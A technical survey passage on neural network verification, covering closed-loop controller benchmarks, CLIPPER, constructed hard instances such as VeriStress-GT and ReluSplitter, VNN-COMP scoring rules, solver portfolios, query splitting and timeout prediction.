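The networks in the competition are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers each, according to Sasaki and colleagues. The airplane controller has the most inputs (12) and outputs (6), not counting the nine advisory scores in VerticalCAS. The tools found that this controller violates its property, so the result for its 12-state system is not a safety proof. Verifiers can handle some much larger networks when they analyse the network without a plant.

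CartPole is difficult for a different reason. Its controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so the tool has to analyze 500 control steps, compared with at most 50 for most of the others. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this frequent interaction makes the enclosures too loose. CROWN-Reach returned "unknown" on an instance listed as "Balancing", which is presumably CartPole.

CORA verified CartPole only after its team reduced the starting set to 40 percent of its width along each of the four axes, which left 2.6 percent of the original volume. Eighty-one pieces of that size, three per axis, would cover the full set. At 227 seconds each, they would take about five hours, but the pieces farther from the centre may be harder to verify.

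No tool has solved the docking benchmark, in which a spacecraft approaches another one. The plant is linear, with four state variables, and the controller has two hidden layers of 256 neurons. The spacecraft has to obey a speed limit that falls as it gets closer:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance.

Sasaki and colleagues blame this nonlinear condition for the difficulty. The margin probably matters too. At the nearest corner of the starting set, the position is (70, 70) and the spacecraft can move at up to 0.28 along each axis, which gives a speed of 0.396 against a limit of 0.403. The starting margin is therefore less than 2 percent, and even a slightly loose enclosure will cross the limit. JuliaReach could verify the property when its team halved the starting speeds, which raises the margin at that corner to about half the limit. But CORA's enclosure grew out of control over the 40 seconds,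 so a larger margin alone might not have been enough for it.

The single pendulum, with only two state variables, also seems to have a small margin. Three tools verified that its angle stays between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 seconds onwards. But immrax lets the controller act continuously instead of every 0.05 seconds, and this small change in timing was enough to reverse the result: it found a run still outside the range at 0.5 seconds.

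### CLIPPER and the discrete-time versions

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) presented CLIPPER, a newer method that treats the whole run as one problem. CLIPPER links one copy of the controller and plant for each time step into a single graph and applies branch-and-bound to that graph. It replaces each nonlinear term in the plant with an upper and a lower linear bound, so linear bound propagation can pass through both the plant and the controller.

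CLIPPER first computes a box of possible states for each step, which is quick but discards the relationships between variables. If the boxes are too loose to prove the property, it passes linear bounds through all the steps together, which preserves many of these relationships. If the bounds are still too loose, it can split the starting set, a neuron, or the state at any later step. With 96 pieces in each case, allowing splits at later steps made the final set 1.4 times smaller for the unicycle and 1.7 times smaller for attitude control than splitting only the starting set.

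CLIPPER never split a neuron in the competition benchmarks. On the unicycle, only 7 of the controller's 500 neurons were unstable in the first pass. Most of the error came from the bounds on the plant, so splitting the state always had a larger estimated benefit than splitting a neuron. This helps explain why the number of neurons is such a poor predictor of verification time in these benchmarks.

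Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 instances from nine of the 2025 benchmarks and report that it solved ten. It proved the property for six of these. For the other four, the property appears to be false, and "solved" means that CLIPPER computed a reachable set. It failed on the quadrotor and the docking problem.

CLIPPER took 1,070 seconds in total on the ten instances it solved. The standard navigation controller took 865 of those seconds, or 81 percent, and the robust one took 105. CORA, which Akinwande and colleagues ran on the same versions, took 265 and 7 seconds. CLIPPER may be slower partly because it stores each set of states as a box aligned with the axes. If a square turns by 45 degrees, the smallest such box around it has twice its area, and the excess carries over to the next step. Akinwande and colleagues think this explains CORA's advantage on the unicycle and navigation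 instances, where the sets rotate as the vehicle turns.

These times cannot be compared with those in the 2026 competition, partly because the hardware differs. Akinwande and colleagues used a desktop with a 16-core processor and a graphics card, while the competition used a server with a 64-core processor. The instances also differ, since CLIPPER's tests leave out the double pendulum, VerticalCAS and CartPole.

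More importantly, the problems themselves are different. The competition's plants move continuously, but CLIPPER works with discrete steps of length δ, using the Euler approximation

x → x + δ · (rate of change of x).

This can change the behaviour considerably. Without its controller, the TORA cart is close to a simple oscillator, which swings with constant amplitude. The Euler approximation multiplies the amplitude by √(1 + δ²) at every step, so with δ = 0.5 the swing triples in ten steps.

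Changing to discrete time also affects the results. Tools in the 2026 competition proved the property for two of the TORA controllers and the single pendulum, but it appears to be false in the discrete versions. CORA verified the continuous quadrotor in 33 seconds but was inconclusive on the discrete one. CROWN-Reach verified the continuous cruise control benchmark in 3 seconds, but when Akinwande and colleagues modified the tool to work in discrete time, it failed on the discrete version.

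One of CLIPPER's six proofs also conflicts with the published description. For the remaining TORA controller, the paper gives a step of one second and requires the cart's position to stay between −2 and 2. But a hand calculation with the Euler formula puts the position between −3.0 and −2.3 after three steps from any permitted starting state, whatever the controller does, so the property would be false. The experiments may have used a shorter step than the paper states.

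Akinwande and colleagues also tried a much larger controller, which brakes a car using images. Earlier researchers had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them undecided. CLIPPER's tests settled 1,116 of these. A simple calculation settled 1,105, because drag alone would slow the car in time even if the network never braked. Analysing the network settled the other 11.

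## Test problems built to be hard in known ways

The two navigation controllers in the competition differed only in their training, but this difference changed many properties of the network at once. To find out which of them makes verification slow, researchers can build networks and vary one property at a time. Troxell and colleagues did this in May 2026 with VeriStress-GT, a program that generates networks together with an argument for the correct answer. They ran five verifiers on 225 of these instances, most with a limit of 600 seconds. The verifiers were α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT, nnenum and Marabou, the successor to Reluplex.

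The networks are classifiers, and there is no plant. The property is robustness, which requires every input within ε of a given point x₀ in each coordinate to get the same class as x₀. The margin μ(x) is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, and the solver looks for an input in this region with a margin of zero or less. No such input exists in any of the problems, so the correct answer is always UNSAT.

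A barrier query has the same form, since the solver must show that an expression keeps its sign over a region. Loose bounds, unstable neurons and small margins should slow down a controller proof for the same reasons. The solving times don't carry over to controllers, because the fully connected networks in the study have 50 or 100 inputs, many more than the controllers in the earlier sections, and the test includes nothing like a nonlinear plant or an error that grows over many control steps.

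The same verifiers can handle some control problems if the plant is made part of the network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes two such benchmarks. The first, cersyve, covers nine control tasks with two to six state variables, and each network file combines the certificate, the controller and the dynamics. The second, LSNC-ReLU, replaces the equations of a quadrotor with a small ReLU network, so a proof applies to that approximation and not to the quadrotor itself.

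### Three constructions

One construction controls the margin directly. For a small ReLU network, an optimiser with one on/off variable per neuron can calculate the distance r* from x₀ to the nearest input that changes the class. If ε is set to 0.999 r*, the network is robust within ε by a very small margin. Troxell and colleagues used multipliers from 0.5 to at least 0.9999, so they could make the problem harder without changing the weights.

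Another construction uses pairs of neurons that are both unstable but never both inactive. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and take two neurons with outputs

max(0, 0.1 + x) and max(0, 0.1 − x).

The network returns the larger of two neurons' outputs, and the property to prove is that this value is always positive. Each neuron's input ranges from −0.9 to 1.1, but the two inputs always add up to 0.2, so the larger one is at least 0.1 and the property holds. A verifier that bounds the neurons separately has to allow for both outputs being zero, so it can't prove the property without splitting.

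The full version has up to 128 pairs, each with its own direction in a space of 100 inputs, and returns the smallest of the pair results. The proof is the same for every pair. Only three of the four on/off combinations are possible for each pair, so a verifier that goes through the combinations for all the pairs together could have to check up to 3¹²⁸, or about 10⁶¹.

The last construction makes size irrelevant. Its first stage applies

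t + max(0, α − x) + max(0, x − β)

to each input, where the interval from α to β contains every permitted value of x. Both neurons are then inactive throughout, and the output is always t. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, for instance, α = 0.3 and β = 0.7 will do. The whole input set collapses to a single point, so the rest of the network has only one input to process, however large it is. Troxell and colleagues put between 1 and 50 layers behind this stage.

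### Size against difficulty

The table gives the number of correct answers, with the average time in seconds in brackets. Unfinished runs count as 600 seconds. The last two rows cover convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across an image. In one group, every layer shrinks any change to the input. In the other, the difference between the outputs of two paired filters is never negative, but bounding each filter separately can give a negative lower bound for that difference.

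| Construction | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact radius | 31 | 19 (242) | 19 (229) | 27 (127) | 19 (99) | 24 (136) |
| Paired neurons | 14 | 13 (70) | 2 (508) | 6 (510) | 14 (21) | unsupported |
| Collapsed input | 5 | 5 (3.6) | 5 (5.6) | 5 (5.3) | 5 (3.9) | unsupported |
| Shrinking layers | 50 | 50 (61) | 50 (8.3) | 50 (232) | 50 (4.1) | 50 (2.0) |
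| Paired filters | 46 | 36 (177) | 34 (168) | 35 (236) | 36 (134) | 31 (204) |

Four verifiers solved all the collapsed-input networks in about 4 to 6 seconds on average, and much of that is probably start-up time. The same four differed widely on the paired-neuron networks, with PyRAT solving all 14 and Marabou solving two. nnenum solved none in either group because it couldn't process the networks, so its results aren't evidence that the problems are hard.

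A few unfinished runs account for most of the time in several of the averages. α,β-CROWN left 12 of the exact-radius instances unsolved. If all 12 ran to the time limit, they took 7,200 of its 7,514 seconds, and the 19 it solved averaged about 17 seconds each.

The clearest comparison of size and margin comes from a smaller experiment that used only α,β-CROWN. Each hidden neuron in the tested networks raises its input to a fixed power, called the degree. Troxell and colleagues pick a point on the boundary between two classes and place the box of permitted inputs a small distance, called the buffer, from that point. The standard network has 100 inputs, 100 hidden neurons, degree 10 and a buffer of 0.005, and each row below changes one of these values. The time limit was 300 seconds.

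| Change | Solved, out of 5 | Mean time when solved (s) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 7.9 |
| 50 hidden neurons | 5 | 6.3 |
| 500 hidden neurons | 5 | 6.8 |
| 300 inputs | 5 | 8.4 |
| Degree 18 | 4 | 8.5 |
| Degree 22 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Buffer of 0.001 | 4 | 6.6 |
| Buffer of 0.0001 | 1 | 7.9 |

Going from 50 to 500 neurons made almost no difference. Reducing the buffer by a factor of 50 caused four of five runs to time out. The runs that finished were as fast as before, so α,β-CROWN either proved a problem within about ten seconds or timed out, rather than slowing down gradually. With only five instances per row, chance also plays a part. In a separate test, an instance of degree 17 timed out while two of degree 18 took less than ten seconds each.

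The correct answers are less certain for these polynomial networks, which account for 22 of the 225 instances. Troxell and colleagues ran a numerical search from 50 random starting points to check that no other part of the class boundary enters the box, but such a search can miss an intersection. The exact-radius answers also depend on an optimiser, but most of the other constructions come with a short proof.

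### Five measurements of difficulty

To describe an instance without running a verifier, Troxell and colleagues take sample points xᵢ from the input set and calculate five numbers, which they call a difficulty profile. In the table, L is the lower bound that interval arithmetic gives on the margin, g is the gradient of the margin at a sample point, and η is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

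| Measurement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Smallest sampled margin | M = smallest μ(xᵢ) |
| Relative gap of the interval bounds | G = (M − L) / (\|M\| + η) |
| Unstable fraction | U = unstable neurons / all neurons |
| Local-region complexity | A = ln(number of distinct gradients in the sample) |
| Effective gradient dimension | D = average of (\|g₁\| + … + \|g_d\|)² / (g₁² + … + g_d² + η) |

To compute A, they divide each gradient by the steepest slope and round the result to a grid, so that nearly equal gradients count as one. For smooth activation functions such as tanh, U is the number of neurons whose slope varies by more than a set threshold.

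For the pair of neurons above, the margin is 0.1 + |x|, so M is 0.1 if the sample includes x = 0. Interval arithmetic gives L = 0, so G is 1. Both neurons are unstable, so U is 1. The gradient is either −1 or 1, so A is ln 2, or about 0.69.

D measures how many inputs the margin depends on. A gradient of (3, 0, 0, 0) gives D = 1, and a gradient of (1, 1, 1, 1) gives D = 4. With only one input, D has to be 1.

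The same measurements work on a closed loop. In the one-neuron system x' = x/2 − tanh(x), the solver had to show that x' is negative from x = 0.5 up to the unsafe boundary. With the boundary at 1.5, M is 0.155 and L is −0.288, so G is 2.9. With the boundary at 1.9, M falls to 0.006 and G rises to 79. The interval bound became only somewhat worse, and most of the increase in G comes from dividing by a smaller margin, so G does not measure looseness alone.

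Troxell and colleagues score each measurement by the probability that an instance that timed out has a larger value than one that was solved. A score of 0.5 means the measurement is useless on its own, and a useful margin should score below 0.5, because small margins are the hard ones. In their discussion, they concentrate on groups with extreme values instead of ranking the five measurements:

- In a set of 90 digit-recognition instances, the last 16 have G above 200,000, far higher than the others. Loose bounds seem to be the main obstacle there.
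- In a set of image-classification instances, seven that at most two verifiers could prove all have D above 1,000.
- In a group of networks whose smallest margin always lies at a corner of the input box, A is zero, yet verifiers slow down or time out as G grows.

They also found that the unstable fraction has little effect on the timeout rate when D is small. This is probably because a verifier can then split the few inputs that matter instead of the neurons, as PyRAT does on small networks. The finding is encouraging for controllers, because D can't exceed the number of inputs. It is at most 2 for the path-following car and at most 12 for the quadrotor in the ARCH competition. CLIPPER favors splitting states over neurons, which fits this explanation.

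Troxell and colleagues considered including the number of parameters in the profile but rejected it because it doesn't distinguish easy large networks from hard small ones. They don't claim that their five measurements are the only useful predictors, and the amount of computation needed limited how often they could repeat runs with different seeds. The pattern for D comes from pooling very different kinds of networks, so it may not hold within any one kind.

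### Adding unstable neurons without changing the output

Handmade networks may have little in common with trained ones. In 2025, Li and Nguyen, in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, took existing networks and made them harder to verify without changing what they compute. Their tool, ReluSplitter, relies on the identity

z = max(0, z − τ) − max(0, τ − z) + τ,

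which is true for every z and τ. In their example, a neuron's input z is always between 3 and 7, so the neuron is always active and never needs a split. ReluSplitter chooses τ = 4.5 and replaces the neuron with two that compute max(0, z − 4.5) and max(0, 4.5 − z). A further neuron in the next layer subtracts one from the other and adds 4.5. If z is 6, the result is 1.5 − 0 + 4.5 = 6, as before. But both new neurons are unstable, since z can be on either side of 4.5. The small network in the example goes from two unstable neurons to four, and from 4 possible on/off combinations to 16.

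This is a stricter test than comparing two trained controllers, because the function is identical and so the answer and the margin are too. Any change in solving time comes from the way the weights represent the function. Li and Nguyen also made control versions with the same number of added neurons but no added instability. These show how much of the slowdown is due to size alone.

The next table gives solving times as multiples of those for the original networks. It covers 41 digit-recognition instances and 156 instances from the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Li and Nguyen ran each instance with five seeds and used the median time.

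| Networks | Verifier | Size only, mean | Destabilised, mean | Destabilised, median | Destabilised, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | α,β-CROWN | 1.07 | 12.6 | 1.10 | 150 |
| Digits | Marabou | 0.77 | 6.6 | 1.72 | 20 |
| Digits | NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 6.4 | 1.29 | 66 |
| Digits | nnenum | 1.58 | 7.5 | 4.73 | 55 |
| ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| ACAS Xu | Marabou | 1.25 | 2.8 | 1.42 | 57 |
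| ACAS Xu | NeuralSAT | 1.13 | 1.9 | 1.19 | 6.7 |
| ACAS Xu | nnenum | 1.10 | 1.4 | 1.15 | 4.9 |

On the digit networks, extra neurons alone changed the mean time by at most 58 percent, while unstable neurons made it 6 to 13 times as large. The means again depend on a few instances. For α,β-CROWN, the median instance took only 10 percent longer, and a single instance contributes 29 percent of the total used to calculate the mean. Li and Nguyen had selected problems that were already easy. On the easiest ones, start-up takes most of the time and hides any effect. The time limit also hides part of the slowdown, because Marabou timed out on 13 of the 41 destabilised networks and α,β-CROWN on three.

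A longer time limit helped little. Li and Nguyen allowed 20 minutes for each of 55 destabilised convolutional networks on which α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT had timed out, and only seven became solvable.

The effect was much weaker on ACAS Xu, where α,β-CROWN didn't slow down on average. These networks have five inputs, compared with 784 for the digit networks, so the difference is consistent with the finding that instability matters less in networks with few inputs. Start-up time could also explain part of the difference, since α,β-CROWN solves most of the original ACAS Xu instances in a few seconds.

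The size-only comparison failed on one set of residual networks, where α,β-CROWN timed out on some of the control versions even though it quickly solved the originals and the destabilised versions. Li and Nguyen don't explain this, but it shows that a harmless change to a network's layout can make a verifier time out. Kaulen and colleagues included destabilised networks in the 2025 verification competition, and the organisers used them again in 2026.

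### Wrong answers near the boundary

Every instance in VeriStress-GT is robust, so any SAT answer is an error. Marabou gave five SAT answers, NeuralSAT two and nnenum one, while α,β-CROWN and PyRAT gave none. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances, and some occurred when ε was 0.999 times the exact radius. If the exact radius is 0.05, for example, the input box ends 0.00005 short of the nearest real counterexample, and a solver that accepts inputs up to 0.0001 outside the box may return that counterexample.

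Competition rules used to have the same problem. Organisers accepted counterexamples that broke a constraint by a small fixed amount, so SAT and UNSAT answers to the same question could both count as correct. Ladner and colleagues changed the rules in 2026 so that a counterexample's input must satisfy its constraints exactly and a standard program recalculates the output. If the output misses its condition by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't treat the result as evidence against another tool's UNSAT answer.

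Even under these rules, NeuralSAT had 94 incorrect results in the 2026 competition, nnenum had 58, and CORA and α,β-CROWN had one each. These counts include SAT answers without a valid counterexample, so they don't measure how many unsafe networks a tool declared safe.

False UNSAT answers are more serious. Troxell and colleagues found one cause by setting ε slightly above the exact radius, so that a counterexample existed. One verifier, which they don't name, checked the competing classes one after another but reported only the last result. It could therefore return UNSAT when an earlier class had a counterexample and the last had none. The developers have since fixed the bug. *SoundnessBench* tests for such errors systematically, using networks with counterexamples that ordinary search methods rarely find.

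A correct proof can also fail to apply to the network that runs in the vehicle, because most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds after every operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) notes that rounding makes the result depend on the order of operations. In single precision, for example, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, because 10⁸ + 1 rounds back to 10⁸, whereas (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1.

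Rounding errors in a controller are usually far smaller, but they matter when the margin is tiny. The car study required W to fall at a rate of at least 10⁻⁶. A single-precision sum over 1,000 neurons can plausibly be off by more than that, so a proof about the deployed controller would need a larger γ or an explicit bound on the rounding error.

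## Time limits, solver portfolios and predicted timeouts

Any large comparison of verifiers needs a time limit, because a single hard query can run for days. Changing the limit can greatly change the mean time while barely affecting the number of solved queries. When the time runs out, someone who needs a proof must decide whether to wait longer, split the query, try another solver or change the controller.

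### Limits and scores in VNN-COMP

In the annual verification competition VNN-COMP, an instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The researchers who propose a benchmark choose its time limits, which can total at most six hours across all its instances. They could use the full six hours on six instances with an hour each, or on 1,080 instances with 20 seconds each, as one benchmark of text classifiers does.

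In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues gave tools 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and nothing for a timeout, and they deducted 150 points for an incorrect result. Faster answers earned no extra points. They rescaled the points so the best tool on each benchmark scored 100. Without this step, results on the text classifiers would have largely determined the ranking, since they made up 40 percent of the instances in the main track.

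The size of the penalty determines whether guessing pays. A tool that answers UNSAT without a proof, and is right with probability p, earns on average

10p − 150(1 − p)

points. This is positive if p is above 93.75 percent. On an image benchmark called CIFAR-100, the tool NNV answered UNSAT for 190 of 200 instances, probably with a method that its developers describe as giving only probabilistic guarantees. The organisers scored the results twice. When they accepted only exact counterexamples, NNV had no errors and came first with 1,900 points. When they allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, 19 of its answers were wrong and its total fell to −1,140. In a safety proof, a timeout is far less harmful than a wrong UNSAT.

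The next table shows how many instances the top three tools solved in some of the 2025 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Instances | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly generated lattice networks | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| cersyve, safety certificates | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 4 | 203,000 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
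| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 185 |
| Text classifiers | 30 | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,070 | 978 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 129 | 112 | 86 |
| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 125 | 67 | 83 |

The number of inputs predicts success better than the number of parameters. Across the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 instances, and the 124 it missed all came from image benchmarks with at least 784 inputs. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the α,β-CROWN team proposed the last two benchmarks in the table and had removed the images that a basic method could already verify. The team contributed at least seven of the 25 benchmarks.

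Problems with few inputs can still be hard. The safety certificates in cersyve are small, but NeuralSAT failed to prove two of the six true properties and PyRAT failed to prove four. CORA solved 11 of the 12 cersyve instances, but one incorrect result brought its total to −40 points, which counted as zero.

The organisers planned to keep broadly the same procedures for VNN-COMP 2026, held in July in Lisbon (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*). NeuralSAT's 94 incorrect results in 2025 would cancel out 1,410 correct answers under that year's penalty, before rescaling.

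### Reading a cactus plot

Competition reports usually show solving times in a cactus plot, where the height of a tool's curve at k is its k-th shortest solving time. The curve ends at the number of instances the tool solved, so a good tool has a curve that stays low and reaches far to the right. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) swaps the axes and plots the share of properties solved against the time budget, so a higher curve is better in its plots.

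In 2025, for example, NeuralSAT checked property φ₂ on the 45 collision-avoidance networks. (This again assumes that the competition lists the properties in order.) Thirty-five runs took 6 to 8 seconds, nearly all of it start-up time. Five took about 20 seconds, and the other five took 66 to 114 seconds. The cactus plot is therefore flat for the first 35 instances, has a small step, and then rises steeply.

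The table shows what shorter limits would have done to these results, counting each unfinished run at the limit.

| Time limit (s) | Solved, out of 45 | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 | 6.9 |
| 30 | 40 | 10.3 |
| 60 | 40 | 13.6 |
| 90 | 41 | 16.4 |
| 116 | 45 | 17.3 |

Raising the limit from 30 to 60 seconds increases the mean by a third, but NeuralSAT solves no additional instances. In the last two rows, by contrast, a slightly longer limit adds four solved instances and hardly changes the mean. A cactus plot shows both cases, because where its curve is steep, changing the limit has little effect on the number of instances solved.

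The effect on the mean can be much larger. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran α,β-CROWN on networks that recognise handwritten digits, with a one-hour time limit. It solved 2,247 of the 2,308 instances that at least one comparable tool could solve. The mean time was 96 seconds, but the 61 unsolved instances contributed 95 of those seconds, because each counted as a full hour even if the run had ended in an error. The solved instances averaged about a second each.

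König also compared the tools at equal cost. A machine with a graphics processor cost about 47 times as much to rent as an ordinary one, so he cut α,β-CROWN's time limit to 77 seconds. It then solved 2,245 instances, only two fewer than before. The mean, calculated the same way, would be about 3 seconds instead of 96.

### Running several verifiers

A cactus plot doesn't show which instances a tool solved, so two tools with identical curves may have solved different ones. In the collision-avoidance example, nnenum took less than two seconds on four of the five instances that were slow for NeuralSAT, and NeuralSAT took about 20 seconds on each of the two φ₁ instances that took nnenum about a minute. Running both tools at once would have avoided all six slow runs.

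A parallel portfolio runs several solvers on the same query at once, takes the first answer and stops the others. König tested how much this helps, using 41 networks that classify digits and 38 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. For each network, he took 100 images and tested whether changing every pixel by up to 0.012 could change the classification. He used eight verifiers with their default settings. Five ran on a single processor core with 3 GB of memory, and the other three used a graphics processor. The study took about 16 years of processor time and one year of graphics processor time.

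The table covers the five processor-only verifiers on ReLU networks without pooling layers, with 2,500 instances for each kind of image.

| Verifier | Digits solved | Digits only it solved | Photographs solved | Photographs only it solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 16 | 841 | 31 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 18 | 76 | 8 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 20 | 400 | 0 |
| Neurify | 871 | 26 | 915 | 119 |
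| BaBSB | 358 | 23 | 307 | 0 |

Each of the five verifiers solved some digit instances that none of the others did. Even BaBSB, the weakest overall, solved 23 such instances. Together the verifiers solved 1,913 instances, but only 42 of these were solved by all five.

Counting only a verifier's unique successes can be misleading. If two verifiers solve the same 100 instances, neither has any unique successes, but a portfolio still needs one of them. König therefore also calculated the Shapley value, which is the average number of instances a verifier adds when the verifiers join a portfolio in random order. In this example, each verifier has a value of 50. For the digits, VeriNet's value is 618 and nnenum's is 600, so together they account for most of the 1,913 instances.

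The gain from a portfolio was modest once König kept the total computing time fixed. He gave two verifiers half an hour each and compared them with one verifier running for an hour:

- On the digits, VeriNet and nnenum together solved 1,817 instances, compared with 1,799 for VeriNet alone, a gain of 1 percent.
- On the photographs, Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963, compared with 915 for Neurify alone, a gain of 5 percent.

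Halving each solver's time lost fewer solved instances than the second solver added. A solver whose cactus curve is steep near the time limit can solve nearly all the instances it can handle in half that time.

Some of the differences between the tools come from unsupported inputs, errors and memory limits rather than from search. Neurify failed on many digit networks because it didn't support their input shape, and every CPU-only tool returned errors on more than half of the photograph instances. nnenum mostly ran out of memory on the digit instances it couldn't solve. When König raised the memory limit from 3 to 30 GB, nnenum timed out on many instances instead and solved few additional ones.

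König also analysed the results of the 2022 competition and found a different pattern. On fully connected networks, the type closest to most controllers, α,β-CROWN solved every instance that any other tool solved, and nine more. Adding another tool could have saved time on individual instances but could not have solved more of them. He attributes the difference mainly to the competition's smaller set of networks, with 17 in the comparable image tests. The teams had also tuned their tools for each benchmark, which may have removed some of the weaknesses seen under default settings.

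### Splitting a query when its time runs out

A timed-out query can also be an opportunity to divide the work. In 2020, Haoze Wu and colleagues added a procedure called split-and-conquer to Marabou. It works as follows:

1. Run the query with a short time limit.
2. If it times out, split it into parts, either by dividing the input region or by fixing a neuron as active or inactive.
3. Put the parts in a queue with a longer limit, and let several processors work through the queue.
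4. Split any part that times out, and raise the limit again.
5. Return SAT as soon as one part is SAT, and UNSAT once every part is UNSAT.

Restarting the solver also abandons a slow run, but it leaves an UNSAT query as large as before. Split-and-conquer divides the query into smaller ones, so it can also help prove that the query is UNSAT.

Whether splitting a query saves work depends on how much easier its parts are to solve. In a hypothetical example, a query needs 600 seconds, the first time limit is 20 seconds and doubles after each split, and each split produces two halves.

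If each half takes 30 percent as long as the query it came from, each of the two halves needs 180 seconds and times out at 40. Each of the four quarters needs 54 seconds and finishes within its limit of 80. The total is 20 + 2 × 40 + 4 × 54 = 316 seconds of computing, about half the original time. With four processors, the answer arrives after 114 seconds.

If the splits are on variables that hardly matter, so that each half takes 90 percent as long as its parent, the procedure splits five times before any part finishes. It ends up with 32 parts that take 354 seconds each. Including the abandoned runs, the total computing time is about 18,000 seconds, or 30 times the original. Even with 32 processors, the answer takes 974 seconds instead of 600.

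Raising the limit at least stops the splitting in this bad case. With a fixed limit of 20 seconds, the procedure would have to split 33 times in succession, producing more than 8 billion parts.

### Predicting which runs will time out

Stopping a solver early saves time if it would have timed out anyway, and the only risk is stopping a run that would have finished. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, trained models to predict whether a run will reach its time limit, using features that describe the branch-and-bound problem. If the models predict a timeout, the verifier stops early in the run.

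This reduced the total running time by 64 percent on average, while the number of instances certified stayed comparable. Nearly all of the saving must come from runs that would have timed out, because stopping solvable runs would have lowered the number certified. Timeouts must therefore have taken roughly two thirds or more of the original running time.

The obvious alternative to predicting timeouts is a shorter limit for every query. In König's tests, α,β-CROWN lost only two of 2,247 digit instances when its limit fell from an hour to 77 seconds, so a predictor could have added little there. Prediction is more useful when some solvable instances take almost the full time limit. With a 60-second limit, NeuralSAT would have lost the five collision-avoidance instances it solved slowly. A good predictor could have let those runs finish while stopping runs that would time out.

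Suppose that out of 100 queries, 80 take 20 seconds each and 20 time out after 600 seconds, for a total of 13,600 seconds. A predictor that stops 15 of the 20 timeouts after 60 seconds saves 8,100 seconds, or about 60 percent. If it also stops one solvable query by mistake, the number solved drops from 80 to 79. This makes little difference to a benchmark score, but someone may have needed that proof.

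### Software verifiers at a 900-second limit

Tools that check a network's program code reach the time limit in many more runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested eight such tools on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 small C programs ranging from single activation functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11 percent of the programs and an incorrect one for 3 percent, so about one in five of their definite answers was wrong.

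The other 86 percent of runs were inconclusive. More than half of these were timeouts, so each tool timed out at least 390 times on average, which adds up to about 98 hours at 900 seconds each. Correct answers were still arriving late in the 900 seconds, so a longer limit would probably add some more. It would be unlikely to resolve most of the inconclusive runs, because the tools couldn't reliably check more than one network layer at a time.

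Software verification is slower partly because it has to model rounding. The activation function x / (|x| + 1) never decreases in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.000003. A network verifier that assumes exact arithmetic would prove that the function never decreases, while a software verifier should find this counterexample.

### When a safety argument needs every proof

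A strong objection to early stopping for controllers is that a barrier certificate needs an UNSAT answer to all three of its queries. If the solver stops during the third, the first two answers don't prove safety. A tool can therefore do well in a competition by solving 95 percent of its instances and still fail to prove a controller safe. Some proofs also need a long run. Reluplex took 50 hours to prove one collision-avoidance property, and a predictor trained with a one-hour limit would probably have stopped it.

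Early stopping is more useful if the time saved is used to try another way of proving the same system safe. In the car study, a different candidate function W would have been enough. In the ARCH competition, switching tools would have helped with the quadrotor, and robust training helped with the navigation robot. A retrained controller also has to perform its task well enough, however.

A valid proof is equally valid on the first attempt or the twentieth, whereas running a statistical test twenty times makes a false positive more likely. The danger is solver bugs, because a portfolio that accepts the first answer will accept a wrong one if a faulty solver finishes first. In 2025, the competition included 50 instances with deliberately hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found all 50, but CORA wrongly answered UNSAT for 18 of them and NeuralSAT for 12. When the answer is UNSAT, a second solver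 or an independent check of the proof is therefore worth the extra time.

For a query that must be answered, running the solvers side by side is safer than predicting timeouts. If two solvers each have their own machine and no time limit, the total computing time is at most twice that of the faster solver, and no provable query goes unproved because of a wrong prediction. Retraining can run on a third machine in the meantime.
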